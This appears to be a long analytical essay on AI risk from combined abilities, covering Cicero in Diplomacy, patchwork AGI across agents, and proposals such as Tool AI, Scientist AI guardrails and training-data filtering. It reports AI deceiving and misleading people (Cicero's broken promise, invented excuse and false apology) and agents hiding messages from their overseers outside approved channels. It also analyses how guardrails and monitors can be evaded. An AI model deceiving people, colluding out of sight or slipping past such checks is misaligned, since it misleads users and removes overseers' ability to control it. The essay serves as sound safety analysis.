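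In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested this further in 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three copies could communicate and four were silent. A copy gained about 0.2 supply centres from the best form of communication, which could easily be chance, and 2.8 from playing France instead of Russia.

Copies of Cicero also played 24 games with people and won 20. They held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every player had been equally good. But Cicero was poor at persuading people. When it suggested a move that a person hadn't planned, the person made that move 11% of the time, compared with 21% when another person suggested it.

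The league games give some evidence that talking did help. Bakhtin and colleagues compared Cicero's final orders with the orders it would have given before that turn's conversations. The conversations raised the number of supported moves it successfully coordinated with other players from 2.1 to 2.6 per game. Human players managed 3.5.

Most of Cicero's strength therefore seems to have come from planning, while talking let it cooperate with people who expected to negotiate. Neither team tested a version of Cicero that sent no messages in games where people were talking. That test would have directly measured how much the negotiator contributed.

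### Whether Cicero deceived people

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talks to, but Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) called it "an expert liar" in *AI Deception* after examining the game records. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would help if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another exchange, after a technical fault took it offline for ten minutes, Cicero said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

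Cicero's design may explain both descriptions. Meta tried to make each message match Cicero's plan at the moment of sending, but the plan could change after the next message. The planner also chose orders only for the current turn, and a network that imitates people filled in the orders for later turns. An intent cannot express a conditional promise such as the one to England, so the filters had little to check that promise against. Even for ordinary orders, the filter for contradictions caught only 65% of them in a test.

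Cicero could also mislead people by saying nothing. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, recalls that when Cicero planned something unwelcome, the filters would reject every honest message as harmful to its position, so it went silent. On the next turn it would often write something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time", and players often forgave it.

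This trick arose because a filter produced the silence and the language model had learned what people write after a silence. It is a small real example of a possibility Carlsmith raised, that modules might interact to produce behaviour nobody intended.

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. By that definition, Cicero deceived people, whatever its plan was when it sent each message. But "expert liar" is too strong. Wongkamjan and colleagues' detector flagged broken commitments in 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other, although only about half of the flagged cases were real. People still suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other.

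### General models at the same board

By 2025, general language models could play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and keeps a private diary for each model. An earlier language-model agent, *Richelieu* (2024), had relied on practice games against itself.

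Duffy and colleagues had each model they benchmarked play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score. Even models with 24 billion weights could finish a game. But between 6% and 14% of orders were invalid, even though the prompt listed every legal one. When the researchers told Devstral-Small to attack instead of holding its ground, its wins rose from three games out of ten to nine.

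Having both abilities in one model didn't guarantee that one would improve the other. In games without negotiation, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on the researchers' scale. With negotiation, its lead shrank to 0.65 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships with its allies may have made it less likely to take their territory.

None of these models played against people or Cicero, so the results don't show whether any of them had reached Cicero's level. Much stronger models have since appeared.

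### What an observer can check

Cicero's intents make part of its planning easy to inspect. An observer can check whether a message matches the list of orders it was based on. Wongkamjan and colleagues could take Cicero's plans from its logs, but they had to ask the human players to write theirs down. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) reuses one of Cicero's models to detect proposals likely to be deceptive. But the intents contain only orders, so an observer can't use them to detect other lies, such as an invented girlfriend or a false apology.

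A general model's diary and chain of thought can cover any subject, including its reasons for betraying an ally. In Payne (2026), *Shall we play a game?*, general models in a simulated nuclear crisis could announce one intention and act on another, and they wrote about 760,000 words of reasoning. However, a model's messages and actions don't have to follow what it has written. The written reasoning can also make a harmful plan look acceptable, as Mythos 5's did during the July incident.

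Checking promises against actions is also harder. Duffy and colleagues used one copy of GPT-4o to find promises in the messages and another to judge whether the model had kept them. By this measure, four models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises, but repeated judgements agreed only moderately.

### Beyond the board

Cicero's planner takes as input a fixed set of 81 map locations, and its only measure of success is a Diplomacy score. It would need retraining even for a different map. By contrast, *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a 46-territory Diplomacy variant set in ancient China, in which seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play from written personas. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had general models play Blood on the Clocktower, a game with secret teams. The models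 carried out elaborate joint bluffs, though he also saw limits in their long-term strategy.

Cicero shows that separate weights don't prevent abilities from combining when someone designs the connection. Its modules could use each other's outputs well enough to beat most of the people it played, whereas Carlsmith's thought experiment had to assume that modules could work together. This supports the fifth step of the argument, that dividing abilities among systems wouldn't help, at least where engineers want the parts to work together.

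But Cicero's abilities stayed within Diplomacy, and the game made them easy to connect. Any deal that matters in Diplomacy can be written as orders on a map, so a list of orders can give the negotiator nearly everything it needs from the planner. The agent in the July incident had to deal with code, false identities and a reviewer's objections, and no short notation covers all of these. Someone who wanted to connect a hacking specialist to a persuasion specialist could have them communicate in ordinary language instead, but each would then have to understand much of the other's work and would be less specialized.

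## The patchwork hypothesis: general ability spread over many agents

Meta's engineers connected Cicero's negotiator and planner on purpose. Abilities might also combine across many AI agents that different companies built for different reasons. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a group of such agents. The group would have all the necessary skills, though no single agent would. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

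This would be a problem for AI safety, because most of its methods deal with one model at a time. A developer can test a general model before releasing it, but a patchwork may have no single developer or release date, and people might not notice for some time how capable it had become. Tomašev and colleagues build on Drexler's idea of many specialised services, but they worry most about groups that nobody planned, since the designers of a planned group could include safeguards.

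The claim that general ability will appear first in a patchwork of agents is partly out of date. Tomašev and colleagues pointed out that single models could reason at PhD level and then make embarrassing mistakes, and that most could handle only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. A year later, GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy network without help. One model may therefore reach general ability before any patchwork does. But if a group can do things that none of its members can, keeping abilities in separate agents offers less protection than it seems to.

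### How a group would do the work

An agent that can't do a task well could pass it to an agent with more skill or better tools. If no agent were good enough, the group could divide the task, describe it differently or have several agents work on it together. Suppose a task needs a set of abilities R, and agent i has the set Sᵢ. The group can attempt the task when

R ⊆ S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ

In words, every ability in R belongs to at least one agent, though no agent needs to have all of them. The agents must also pass their results to one another in a usable form, which the formula leaves out.

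Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report:

1. Agent A coordinates the work. It asks agent B, which can search the web, for company filings and market news.
2. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a report.

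None of the four could produce the report alone. D can do the calculations, for example, but needs C to extract the figures first. An effort to gain power could be split among agents in the same way, with one finding out who controls a budget, another winning that person's trust and a third moving the money.

Agents from different companies need a common way to find one another and exchange work. Two published standards help. The Model Context Protocol connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent lets agents communicate with other agents. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may matter as much as improving the agents themselves. A market would add prices, so an agent could buy a skill it lacked without knowing how the seller works.

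They also expect the market to favour variety, because the best general models cost too much for most tasks and businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. In *Position*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that systems of many agents can be more efficient than one model that has to learn everything. But many of the cheap specialists on sale are general models adapted to one job, so the market may contain far fewer kinds of model than kinds of agent.

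The group's ability could also jump while every agent stays the same. A better orchestrator, the component that assigns the work, might let the group do tasks it had always failed, yet tests of the individual agents would show no change. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups can complete and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

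### Firms as group agents

Tomašev and colleagues compare such groups to firms, drawing on work by List and others on group agents. A group agent can have beliefs and goals that differ from those of its members, and an ordinary voting rule can produce this difference. Suppose three directors are deciding whether to buy a supplier, and each would buy it only if the purchase were both legal and profitable.

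| Director | Is it legal? | Is it profitable? | Would this director buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company votes on the two questions separately and buys whenever both get a majority, it will buy the supplier against the judgement of two of its three directors, even though nobody has made a mistake or broken a rule. A network of AI agents that combines its members' answers could act against most members' judgement in the same way.

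A group can also pursue a goal that none of its parts has. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, use the example of actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning:

- the actor chooses the action a that makes the predicted reward q(a) as high as possible
- the critic chooses the prediction rule q that brings q(a) as close as possible to the real reward r

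The actor cares only about the prediction, and the critic only about accuracy. Together they behave as if they were trying to maximise r.

Jørgensen and colleagues propose that a group counts as one agent when people can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. On this criterion alone, almost anything would count as an agent, since even a stone could be treated as rationally pursuing the goal of being satisfied with whatever happens. They therefore distinguish trivial cases, in which the supposed agent never changes its behaviour when circumstances change.

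In an actor-critic system, an engineer chooses the reward and connects the parts. It is much less clear how often groups of agents would acquire a common goal without an engineer. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) discusses automated corporations as a route to very capable AI and describes emergence in groups of agents as poorly understood.

### Different models, or one model in different roles

The phrase "multi-agent system" can refer to agents that run on different models with different strengths, or to copies of one model with different instructions and tools. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) reports that most current systems are of the second kind.

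| | Different models | Copies of one general model |
|---|---|---|
| What divides the abilities | The weights | Instructions, tools and permissions |
| What an agent could do with new instructions and tools | Whatever its own model can do | Any job in the group |
| What the group loses with one agent | Perhaps an ability | Some speed |
| Mistakes | Agents may catch one another's | Agents are more likely to share them |

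Either arrangement could produce the financial report. If A, B, C and D are copies of one general model, each has the skill to do the whole job, and they differ only in which tools they are allowed to use. Giving B a way to run code would then remove the need for D.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* tested how much a team of copies of one model adds over a single agent. The researchers had one agent play every role in turn within a single conversation, on tasks that included coding, mathematics and travel planning. It did about as well as the team and cost less to run, since it didn't have to reread material the roles shared. The researchers also give a short proof that the model will write the same thing whether it is described as one agent or several, provided it gets the same instructions and visible history at every step and any randomness is the same.

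Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, but the proof doesn't depend on the model. Copies still have some practical advantages. They can work at the same time and read different documents, and a copy that hasn't seen the writer's reasoning may judge the result more independently.

Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a good example of abilities spread over several models instead of combined in one. Its Fugu-Ultra system divides work among a pool of models that includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but looks like a single model to the user. A trained orchestrator writes a plan of up to five steps. For each step it specifies the task, the model that should do it and an "access list" of the earlier results that model may see.

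Fugu-Ultra beat all three of those models on seven of eleven benchmarks, tied with the best of them on one and scored slightly lower than the best on three. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, it scored 73.7%, compared with 69.2% for Opus 4.8. Some of the other gains were tiny. On a longer task, in which the system ran 123 experiments to improve the training of a small language model, its average lead over the best single model was smaller than the variation between runs.

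So different models can gain from working together, but these results are only weak evidence for the patchwork hypothesis because all three models are general and could attempt every task alone. A better test would use agents that each fail completely at some necessary part of the work.

Sakana AI also says Fugu-Ultra roughly matches Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Fable 5, which the public couldn't use at the time, on several benchmarks. If that holds for dangerous tasks too, withholding the strongest model won't fully keep its abilities from the public, because someone could approximate them by combining weaker models.

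### What a group needs before it can seek power

A group of agents that has every necessary skill still can't use them to gain power unless its work serves one aim, results pass between agents, and the plan persists as individual agents start and finish their jobs. These conditions could arise in several ways.

| Source | Aim | Communication | Where the plan is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A designer | Built into the system | Fixed connections | Ordinary software |
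| An orchestrating model | Its instructions, or a goal of its own | Messages it writes to each agent | Its notes |
| Collusion | Interests the agents happen to share | Messages, shared files or prices | Notes that several agents can reach |
| A person | The person's ambition | The person passes results along | The person's memory and files |

Carlsmith's company run by modules is an example of the first row.

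An orchestrating model can supply all three things by itself, even if it isn't good at the jobs it hands out. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with only 7 billion weights to direct much stronger ones, and the group outperformed each of its members on difficult reasoning tests. This supports part of Ngo's worry about a coordinator that uses other systems' skills. But the tests consist of self-contained problems with right answers, and dividing up such a problem is much easier than the long-running coordination Ngo had in mind.

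Such a coordinator could also manage more agents directly than a human executive can manage people. Large firms have layers of managers partly because nobody has time to talk to everyone. *From AGI to ASI* notes that an AI chief executive might in effect talk to every employee, so a very large group could follow one plan with little information lost between layers.

Agents can collude without a coordinator, and sometimes without exchanging messages. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high just by monitoring the market. Sellers can easily coordinate on high prices without communicating because they all benefit and can see what the others charge. But an effort to gain power would require agents to do different jobs in the right order, which they could hardly arrange through prices alone.

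Agents left to themselves have so far been bad at this kind of cooperation. *Superminds Test* (2026) studied MoltBook, a network on which large numbers of AI agents post and reply to one another. The agents as a group did no better than single leading models on hard reasoning problems, rarely combined information held by different agents, and often failed at trivial coordination. Most posts got no reply. In AISI's July 2026 tests, one agent's notes did help later agents, but those agents were all working on the same kind of hacking challenge, so they shared an aim from the start.

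### A person who supplies the plan

Carlsmith's account of dangerous AI requires the AI system to have advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. But people already make plans that last for years, and they know what power can bring. If an ambitious person supplies the planning and strategic awareness, the AI system needs only the advanced capability.

An intelligence agency might have a system that is superb at hacking, manipulation and analysis but never sets itself a goal. The agency's officers would choose a target, such as a foreign ministry. Once the system was inside the ministry's network, they would decide whether to act on what it found or stay hidden, and what to do if somebody became suspicious. They would also protect the operation from discovery and expand it if it worked. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, already followed this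 division of labour. The worm was highly sophisticated, but people did all the planning, which took years.

On this view, a catastrophe could come earlier than Carlsmith's argument suggests, because a system may become very good at difficult tasks well before it can plan on its own. The timing looks less certain than it did in 2025, now that OpenAI's Astra models have planned whole attacks on the Zero Energy range on their own. Still, planning an attack that lasts a day or two is much easier than planning a political career or a coup, so people may remain better at long-term strategy for some time.

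When a person does the planning, the person and the system together still have all three of Carlsmith's properties, so his argument applies to the pair. But the pair is in some ways easier to stop than a system that does its own planning. Police and courts know how to deal with people, and a developer can close a customer's account. Messages between the people giving orders and the systems carrying them out can reveal the operation. A person can also direct far fewer systems than an AI planner could.

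AI is broader than a nuclear weapon or a virus, since the same system could help with hacking, propaganda, research and strategy. It also costs almost nothing to copy, and it keeps improving, so rules that suit this year's system may not suit next year's. These differences count against the related objection that AI poses no new problem because people have always misused powerful technology.

Misuse of AI systems by people could become a danger sooner than AI systems acting entirely on their own, so it deserves attention even though the latter may be the greater danger in the long run. Solving the problem of AI systems with bad goals would not necessarily prevent misuse, which depends largely on who has access and what they do with it. Training models to refuse harmful requests helps, but *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that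 people can misuse several models together even when each is safe by itself.

It is harder to say whether the result would be permanent. If one person gained lasting control over everyone else, humanity would lose the ability to decide its own future, even if most people survived. But rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and technicians, who can refuse orders. A person whose AI systems could also do the work of guards and administrators would be much harder to remove.

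Tomašev and colleagues also consider a group of agents that sets its own objectives and pays human experts for narrow tasks or physical work. They would still count this group as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense. The people it hires might know nothing about the overall plan.

### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection, in the hope that a failure in one layer won't coincide with failures in the others.

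- Market design: agents trade in a controlled environment with monitored channels to the internet and the financial system. Each has a permanent identity tied to its legal owner and a registered role that limits its tools. Before taking on risky work, it has to deposit money, which it loses if it causes harm through malice or negligence. An agent that runs code can't directly call one that holds data, and has to go through a slow, monitored gateway.
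- Agent safety: every agent has to meet minimum standards before it joins. It must resist manipulation, for example, and authorised people must be able to stop it. Stopping a whole group also requires a record of the work its members have passed to others.
- Monitoring: software looks for sudden jumps in what groups can do and for growing concentrations of resources. Some of the thresholds stay secret, so that agents can't keep their activity just below them.
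- Regulation: the law assigns liability for what a group does, much as it holds a company responsible for its employees' work. Insurers charge risky agents more, and regulators keep any one group from acquiring too much computing power.

Most of these measures don't yet exist in developed form, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge the difficulties. A market sealed off from the world would be safe but nearly useless, and each channel to the outside is a possible leak. Careful agents cost more to run, so careless ones may undercut them unless customers will pay extra for a safety certificate. The rules also need a central enforcer, and a powerful company or the agents themselves might gain control of it.

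They nevertheless think a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators could observe the transactions between agents and wouldn't have to understand what goes on inside one very large network.

### Whether distribution makes power-seeking harder

Working together can make agents perform worse. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, always with the same tools and computing budget. Teams did up to 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On a planning task in which each step limits the next, every kind of team did worse, by between 39% and 70%. Teams can lose information between agents and can also spread errors. Agents working independently amplified errors about 17-fold, compared with about 4-fold when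 a central agent checked the work.

An effort to gain power is more like the planning task, which supports relying on separation. But the group could leave all the planning to one agent and give the others only the parts that divide easily. The teams also had the same total budget as a single agent, and someone who badly wants the result could give a team a larger budget. Kim and colleagues also found that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds at a task more than about 45% of the time. As models improve, there may therefore be less reason to form groups, but only because one agent can do the job.

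Messages between agents are easier to inspect than the inside of a neural network. An access list like Fugu-Ultra's records who received which result, and an investigator could use it to reconstruct how a harmful plan came together. This works only if the messages go through the official channel and someone has time to read them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents the company meant to run separately had left one another messages in places it hadn't provided for communication. Even a complete record may look innocent, because an auditor and a thief could both ask for a summary of a company's payment procedures.

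Different owners provide a more robust kind of protection, because each can refuse. How much this helps depends on how many alternatives there are. Suppose an effort needs six services and each supplier independently refuses 30% of the time. With one possible supplier for each service, the effort gets everything it needs only 12% of the time (0.7⁶). With three possible suppliers for each, it succeeds 85% of the time:

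(1 − 0.3³)⁶ ≈ 0.85

However, the chance of getting through without a single refusal is still 12%. If a supplier that refuses can warn the rest, and the client can't come back under a new name, the extra suppliers are much less useful to the client. This is a good argument for the permanent identities and shared reputations in Tomašev and colleagues' proposal.

If all the suppliers use copies of the same model, however, their decisions will tend to agree. If one supplier refuses a client, the others probably will too. But a request worded cleverly enough to fool one copy will probably fool them all, in which case nobody raises the alarm.

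A group also has connections that people can cut. If they revoke a password, block a payment or shut down the agent that holds the plan, the remaining agents may have no way to use their skills. Cutting off an ordinary member achieves less because the group may be able to work without it. Sakana AI advertises that customers can exclude any model from the pool without retraining the orchestrator, which helps companies with privacy rules but would also help a group that had lost a member. Cuts are most effective when they remove something hard to replace, such as a bank account that took months to open or a large supply of computing power.

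## Proposals to build systems with one ingredient missing

Some researchers would rather prevent a system from becoming able to combine its abilities than cut off the bank account or password of one that already can. They propose systems that never act on their own, that lack a particular ability, or that can't reach enough tools in one episode to do much with what they know. They generally accept that a system with every ingredient would be dangerous, so their proposals depend on the system not gaining the missing one later.

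### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre breaks artificial general intelligence down into three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He thinks the danger is greatest when a system has all three at or above the level of the most capable people. In his view, this combination makes humans so effective and would let AI systems replace them entirely.

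More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries used the same scheme when they drew up shared research priorities after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. The first three rows below are their examples.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Low | Low | High |
| Robotic lawn mower | High | Low | Low |
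| Future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver | High | Low | High |
| General model working as an agent | High | High | High |

The Singapore group considers the first two easy to control, and considers the risk of losing control of the car negligible because it can only drive. This is reasonable, but the car is an example that favors their view, since driving brings very little power. Carlsmith's system that excels at hacking and copying itself would get the same three scores as the car but could be very dangerous. Low generality is reassuring only if the few things a system does well don't bring power.

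Aguirre draws four kinds of rule from his scheme:

- Companies measure and report the computing power they use to train and run AI.
- Governments set hard caps on both, enforced partly by security features in the chips.
- Developers of systems that combine all three properties are strictly liable for harm, meaning that they pay even if they weren't careless. Developers of more limited systems get a safe harbour from this liability.
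- Safety requirements rise with risk, and the most capable systems need extensive guarantees before anyone develops or deploys them.

Caps on computing power are the easiest of these proposals to enforce, because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. But computing power is only a rough guide to whether a system can combine its abilities. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the Zero Energy range typically cost $168 each, and any cap that leaves room for ordinary business use would allow a run of that size. Caps on training could still prevent developers from building more capable models.

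The liability rule targets the combination itself and gives companies a financial reason to leave out an ingredient. But it would have to specify who counts as the combination's builder. One company might sell a general model that only answers questions, and a customer might then add the scaffold that makes it autonomous.

Aguirre recommends building "Tool AI" rather than stopping AI development. Tool AI can be extremely capable, as long as it lacks at least one of the three properties. He expects people to combine such tools into larger systems under human oversight. Those systems would have the same strengths and weaknesses as the company run by modules in Carlsmith's example.

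In March 2025, Aguirre could still describe existing systems as capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope. That description no longer fits the leading models. Rules against combining capability, generality and autonomy would now require developers to remove one of these properties from those models, whereas earlier the rules would have kept developers from adding the third.

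The Singapore group gives a way to limit each property. Restricting what an agent can access limits autonomy, suppressing particular abilities limits generality, and using a weaker model limits intelligence. Many requests, such as factual questions or document summaries, don't need the strongest model. The group concludes that developers have many methods to choose from, but that the methods aren't always reliable and the resulting systems aren't always competitive in practice.

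### A scientist without aims

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contains the most developed proposal for leaving out autonomy. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without trying to influence them.

Their analysis of agency resembles Aguirre's but divides it differently. An agent needs intelligence, affordances (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They argue that a system needs all three to threaten human control, so removing one would prevent most of the danger. The Scientist AI has no goals and, as a further precaution, very few affordances, since it can only answer questions with probabilities. It can still be intelligent and know about every subject.

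The proposed system has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data, and weighs them by this rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

A theory therefore gets more weight if it is short and makes the data likely. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting probability, so a theory 10 bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less likely. The second part, an inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories, giving more weight to the more probable ones. Suppose two equally short theories explain the evidence on a new drug equally well, but one puts the chance of liver damage at 2% and the other at 40%. The system should answer 21%, whereas an ordinary network might settle on the first theory and answer 2%.

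Two other features should keep the system from acquiring goals. First, because training text is full of people's goals, the system treats a sentence in a book as evidence that someone wrote it, and separately estimates whether it is true. Second, the system keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to pursue a goal over time.

A Scientist AI could still make many predictions useful for gaining power, such as which message would persuade an official or what would happen if one company controlled its rivals' data service. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse it to design a bioweapon or plan a propaganda campaign. The previous cases suggest that an ambitious person could supply the goals it lacks.

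They also discuss agents that have goals but only narrow abilities. A general system could write training examples in one field, and developers could use them to train a specialist that knows little about persuasion or hacking. The researchers think such a specialist couldn't escape human control by itself, even if it were superhuman in its field. But if it had the goal of preserving itself, it might collude with agents that have the skills it lacks, or find a way to create a more capable version of itself. The researchers therefore consider systems with no agency the safest.

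### Turning the predictor into an agent

It takes very little software to give a predictor something like a goal:

1. The software asks what an agent would do next to reach a certain goal.
2. It carries out the answer.
3. It adds what happened to the next question and starts again.

Bengio and colleagues raise this objection themselves. The loop supplies everything they left out, because the question contains the goal, the growing record serves as memory, and the software can act. The result resembles Carlsmith's example of an automated chief executive, in which a predictor that only answered questions helped a company pursue earnings.

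They propose using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the harm an answer or action could do and blocks it if the risk is too high. The guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. They add that technical measures can't solve the problem alone and that laws and treaties are also necessary, since someone who deliberately builds the loop can leave out the guardrail.

The design has since developed in this direction. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting any agency the system needs into a scaffold whose code people can inspect, and having the predictor check what the scaffold does. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the scaffold proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates the consequences, and fixed criteria then determine whether the patch is installed, needs a person's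 approval or is replaced by a safer alternative.

The rule in the 2026 design compares releasing an answer with withholding it:

Δ = log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld

For a probability p, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). The guardrail withholds the answer when Δ reaches a threshold, α. If α is 1, the guardrail allows an answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2% (Δ ≈ 0.7) but withholds one that raises it from 1% to 3% (Δ ≈ 1.1).

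Steps that each pass this rule can together create a large risk. Suppose each of ten steps doubles the odds of harm. Every step has a Δ of about 0.7 and passes, but together they raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to about 51%. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit for the whole run, and they state that checking each step doesn't guarantee staying below it, so they have to assume this separately. Comparing every step with the start of the run would catch this example, but it might also stop long, useful jobs in which small risks add up.

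A planner that searches through many options can also find harmful plans that the guardrail wrongly passes, a problem the judgement predictor in Carlsmith's company had too. If the guardrail passes one harmful plan in a thousand, its errors are independent, and the scaffold proposes a thousand different harmful plans, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A guardrail that spends more computation on doubtful cases would make fewer errors, but the scaffold can also search for longer.

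The rule also treats doing nothing as the safe choice. Declining to answer a question is usually safe, but an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records may do more harm by stopping.

The 2026 paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, which is that training might accidentally produce a predictor with hidden aims:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones at any given level of error, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that the trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that C is modest because training never rewards the predictor for what happens after it answers. The proof is only as strong as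 these arguments, and the paper doesn't measure either number for a working system.

The theorem doesn't answer the objection about scaffolds because it doesn't cover the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. It also excludes deliberate misuse and the interaction of several predictors. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build the Scientist AI, describes agentic extensions as a current research direction in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources to LawZero in July 2026 to train and test core components at scale, according to LawZero (2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for models such as Claude and Gemini.

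The Scientist AI may become a good monitor for agents before it becomes an alternative to them. The short-term version in the 2025 plan is a fine-tuned general model, which may have picked up human-like aims from its original training. The stronger safety argument applies to a system trained from scratch.

### Leaving an ability out of the weights

Other researchers accept building agents but want them to lack a dangerous ability. The most direct way is to filter the training data. A classifier scans the text before or during the first stage of training and excludes material on a chosen subject, so the model never learns from it.

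*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) proposes excluding individual tokens from training instead of whole documents. If a long article on the history of medicine contains two sentences about growing a dangerous virus, the model can still learn from the rest. In experiments with models of up to 1.8 billion weights, this removed unwanted knowledge with less loss of other knowledge than filtering whole documents. It suppressed the unwanted knowledge more in larger models, and it still worked when the classifier that selected the tokens made mistakes, provided the model had enough training. Filtering was less effective when it started late in training.

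Unlearning is the main alternative. The developer trains a model on everything, then trains it further to give poor answers on the chosen subject or to change its internal representation of that subject. This conveniently works on a finished model, but it also impairs some harmless uses of the same knowledge, and the ability comes back easily. Casper and colleagues (2025) observed that even the most tamper-resistant methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

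Filtering training data is much harder to undo than methods applied after training. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological hazards from a model's training data, and the model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject through fine-tuning as models protected by those later methods. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work on language models as showing that filtering takes orders of magnitude more fine-tuning computation to undo.

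These comparisons depend on how hard the attacker tries. *DETER* (2026) measures how much fine-tuning a model needs to match one trained without filtering, and adjusts the attacker's learning rate because a badly chosen one would make any defence look strong. It also tries to improve on filtering by using the excluded text to make the model harder to retrain.

Durability matters less when a company keeps the weights to itself, since outsiders can't fine-tune them freely. But the company can restore the ability whenever it likes. Rathi and Radford found that a developer could put the missing knowledge back fairly efficiently without retraining from scratch, although an attacker would still find it expensive. Restoring it is useful if the developer wants a version for trusted biologists.

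Some researchers try to get models with and without an ability from one training run by confining the ability to weights they can remove. In gradient routing, for example, the developer labels text on a sensitive subject and lets that text change only a reserved part of the network. Deleting that part afterwards should remove the ability. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* mentions the advantage of producing two models, one with the sensitive ability for trusted users and one without. General models normally have no such reserved parts, so this would change the third step of the argument, that the weights hold all the abilities together. The method works only if the ability stays in the reserved part, and some of it will end up elsewhere if unlabelled text teaches the same thing.

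An agent may also be able to use knowledge it was never trained on. A model trained without virology can still read a virology paper if its scaffold includes web search. It will probably understand the paper less well than a model that studied the subject, but this will matter less the more generally capable the model is.

### Biology is easier to remove than persuasion

Developers of biological models already filter their training data. The data for Evo 2, which models DNA, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the data for the protein model ESM3-open excludes a large set of viral proteins. Filtering suits biology because much of the dangerous material is specialised and easy to recognise. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) lists high costs, classification errors and damage to data quality among the difficulties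 of filtering. Whether a text is harmful can also depend on its context, and a filter has to work in many languages.

The abilities most useful for gaining power are spread much more widely through training data than knowledge of how to design dangerous viruses. Suppose a collection of a billion documents has 100,000 on designing such viruses and 300 million that contain some persuasion, such as adverts, novels, court rulings and family arguments. A classifier that catches 95% of each would miss 5,000 documents on viruses and 15 million with persuasion. Those 15 million are enough for a model to learn persuasion, and the developer would have removed more than a quarter of the collection.

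This is a rough comparison of some abilities a developer might want to leave out:

| Ability | How easy it is to find in training text | Ordinary work that would suffer |
|---|---|---|
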